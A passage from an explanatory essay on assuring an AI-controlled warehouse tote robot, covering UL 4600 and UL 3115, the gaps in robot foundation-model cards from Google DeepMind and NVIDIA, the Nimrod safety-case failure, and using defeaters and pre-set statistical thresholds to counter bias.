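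The standard is more demanding about what happens after approval. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain that the standard requires companies to keep measuring whether the safety case remains valid and to act when it does not. For the tote robot, the number of protective stops per hour would be a suitable safety performance indicator. Ratiu and colleagues also propose monitoring the indicators themselves, which would help detect a faulty counter that kept reporting eight stops an hour.

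UL 4600 fits the robot's base better than its arm because the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), was written around road vehicles. Many of its prompts were expected to apply to other autonomous systems, but it was not meant to cover those systems extensively.

UL 3115 applies to AI-based products in general. It is an outline of investigation, a document that its publisher can update faster than a standard. SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* lists robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy, fairness and security among the qualities UL 3115 covers. The testing company UL Solutions sells the assessments. For robots, its *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends UL 3115 alongside functional-safety assessments against SIL 2 and PL d, so UL 3115 does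 not replace a performance level.

In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone says the company currently does this work entirely by reviewing documents, without physical testing. That is hard to reconcile with his description, elsewhere in the interview, of testing how a system responds under different conditions. A certificate covers one version and one use case at one point in time, which matches the version field in the tote robot's statement. But if the assessor only reads documents, the certificate adds little independent evidence that the robot moved 594 of 600 totes.

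### Model cards for robot policies

Developers of robot foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to their own robots, publish model cards with basic facts about each model. These cards contain few of the fields that a supplier who buys such a model needs for a capability statement.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. After further training on two new types of robot, the model succeeded in up to 53.3 percent of attempts on one and 75.6 percent on the other, but the card does not give the number of trials. It covers known limitations in one sentence, which describes the model as limited in generalising to unfamiliar tasks and in controlling robots with many joints. The developers tracked collision rates, but the card does not report them.

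The card is clearer about scope. It excludes risks from mobile platforms because the developers mainly tested standing robots with two arms, so the maker of the tote robot could not use it as evidence for a robot on wheels. It also recommends separate functional-safety mechanisms for each type of hardware. Google DeepMind's card for the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 lists no limitations and refers readers to the card of the general model the planner is based on.

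A card for a single task can be more specific. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) describes a policy that a Unitree G1 uses to pick up an apple and put it down. It lists the robot, the version and the number of demonstrations used for training (402). NVIDIA evaluated the policy on a real G1, but the card gives neither a success rate nor a number of trials. *Safety & Security*, NVIDIA's supplement to the card for the earlier GR00T N1.6, states that the company has not tested the model for critical applications that require functional safety, and it leaves any safeguards to the user.

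The model card *GR00T N1.7* describes a version that another developer adapted to a two-armed robot, and it is unusually open about its evidence. The developer compared the model's predicted movements only with recorded ones, and the card includes a warning that there are no results from a real robot. That warning is more useful to an engineer than a success rate reported without the number of trials, because it shows which tests are still missing.

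### A case written to fit the decision

A company that has already bought 50 tote robots has a strong reason to conclude that they are safe. Its engineers could choose favourable trials, define the operating domain around those trials and write a convincing argument. The UL 4600 standard leaves room for this. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard leaves it to the creator of the safety case to define "safe". *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that the assessor must be independent but can work for the same company.

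In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case from 2004–05, which Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, describes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The military had outsourced it to the manufacturers, and the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it. Forty percent of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave calls such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe.

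Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators and maintenance staff a major role. For the tote robot, those staff would include the shelf stackers, who probably know how often totes get wedged together.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for writers to search their own argument systematically for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and to document the search. This helps counter bias. External reviewers do too, but they usually arrive near the end. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish defeaters that contradict a claim from those that weaken its support. A recording of the robot failing to stop for a person would contradict the claim about the protective stop. Learning that the supplier ran all 600 trials in one tidy aisle would remove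 much of the reason to believe the success rate, without showing that it is wrong.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that developers may reason towards the conclusion they want, and relies on a separate negative part of the case to counter this. The practice is still immature. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that people describe defeaters (reasons an argument might be wrong) inconsistently and without a documentation standard, and proposes a structured record for each one.

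A search for defeaters can become a formality if the people who want the robots also decide when each doubt has been answered. Numbers fixed in advance are harder to manipulate. Suppose the company writes down before the trials that it will accept at most one badly placed tote in 1,000 moves, with 95 percent confidence. The upper bound of 0.79 percent is about eight in 1,000, so the robot fails to meet the limit. The company can still raise the limit, but the dated record will show that it did so after seeing the result.
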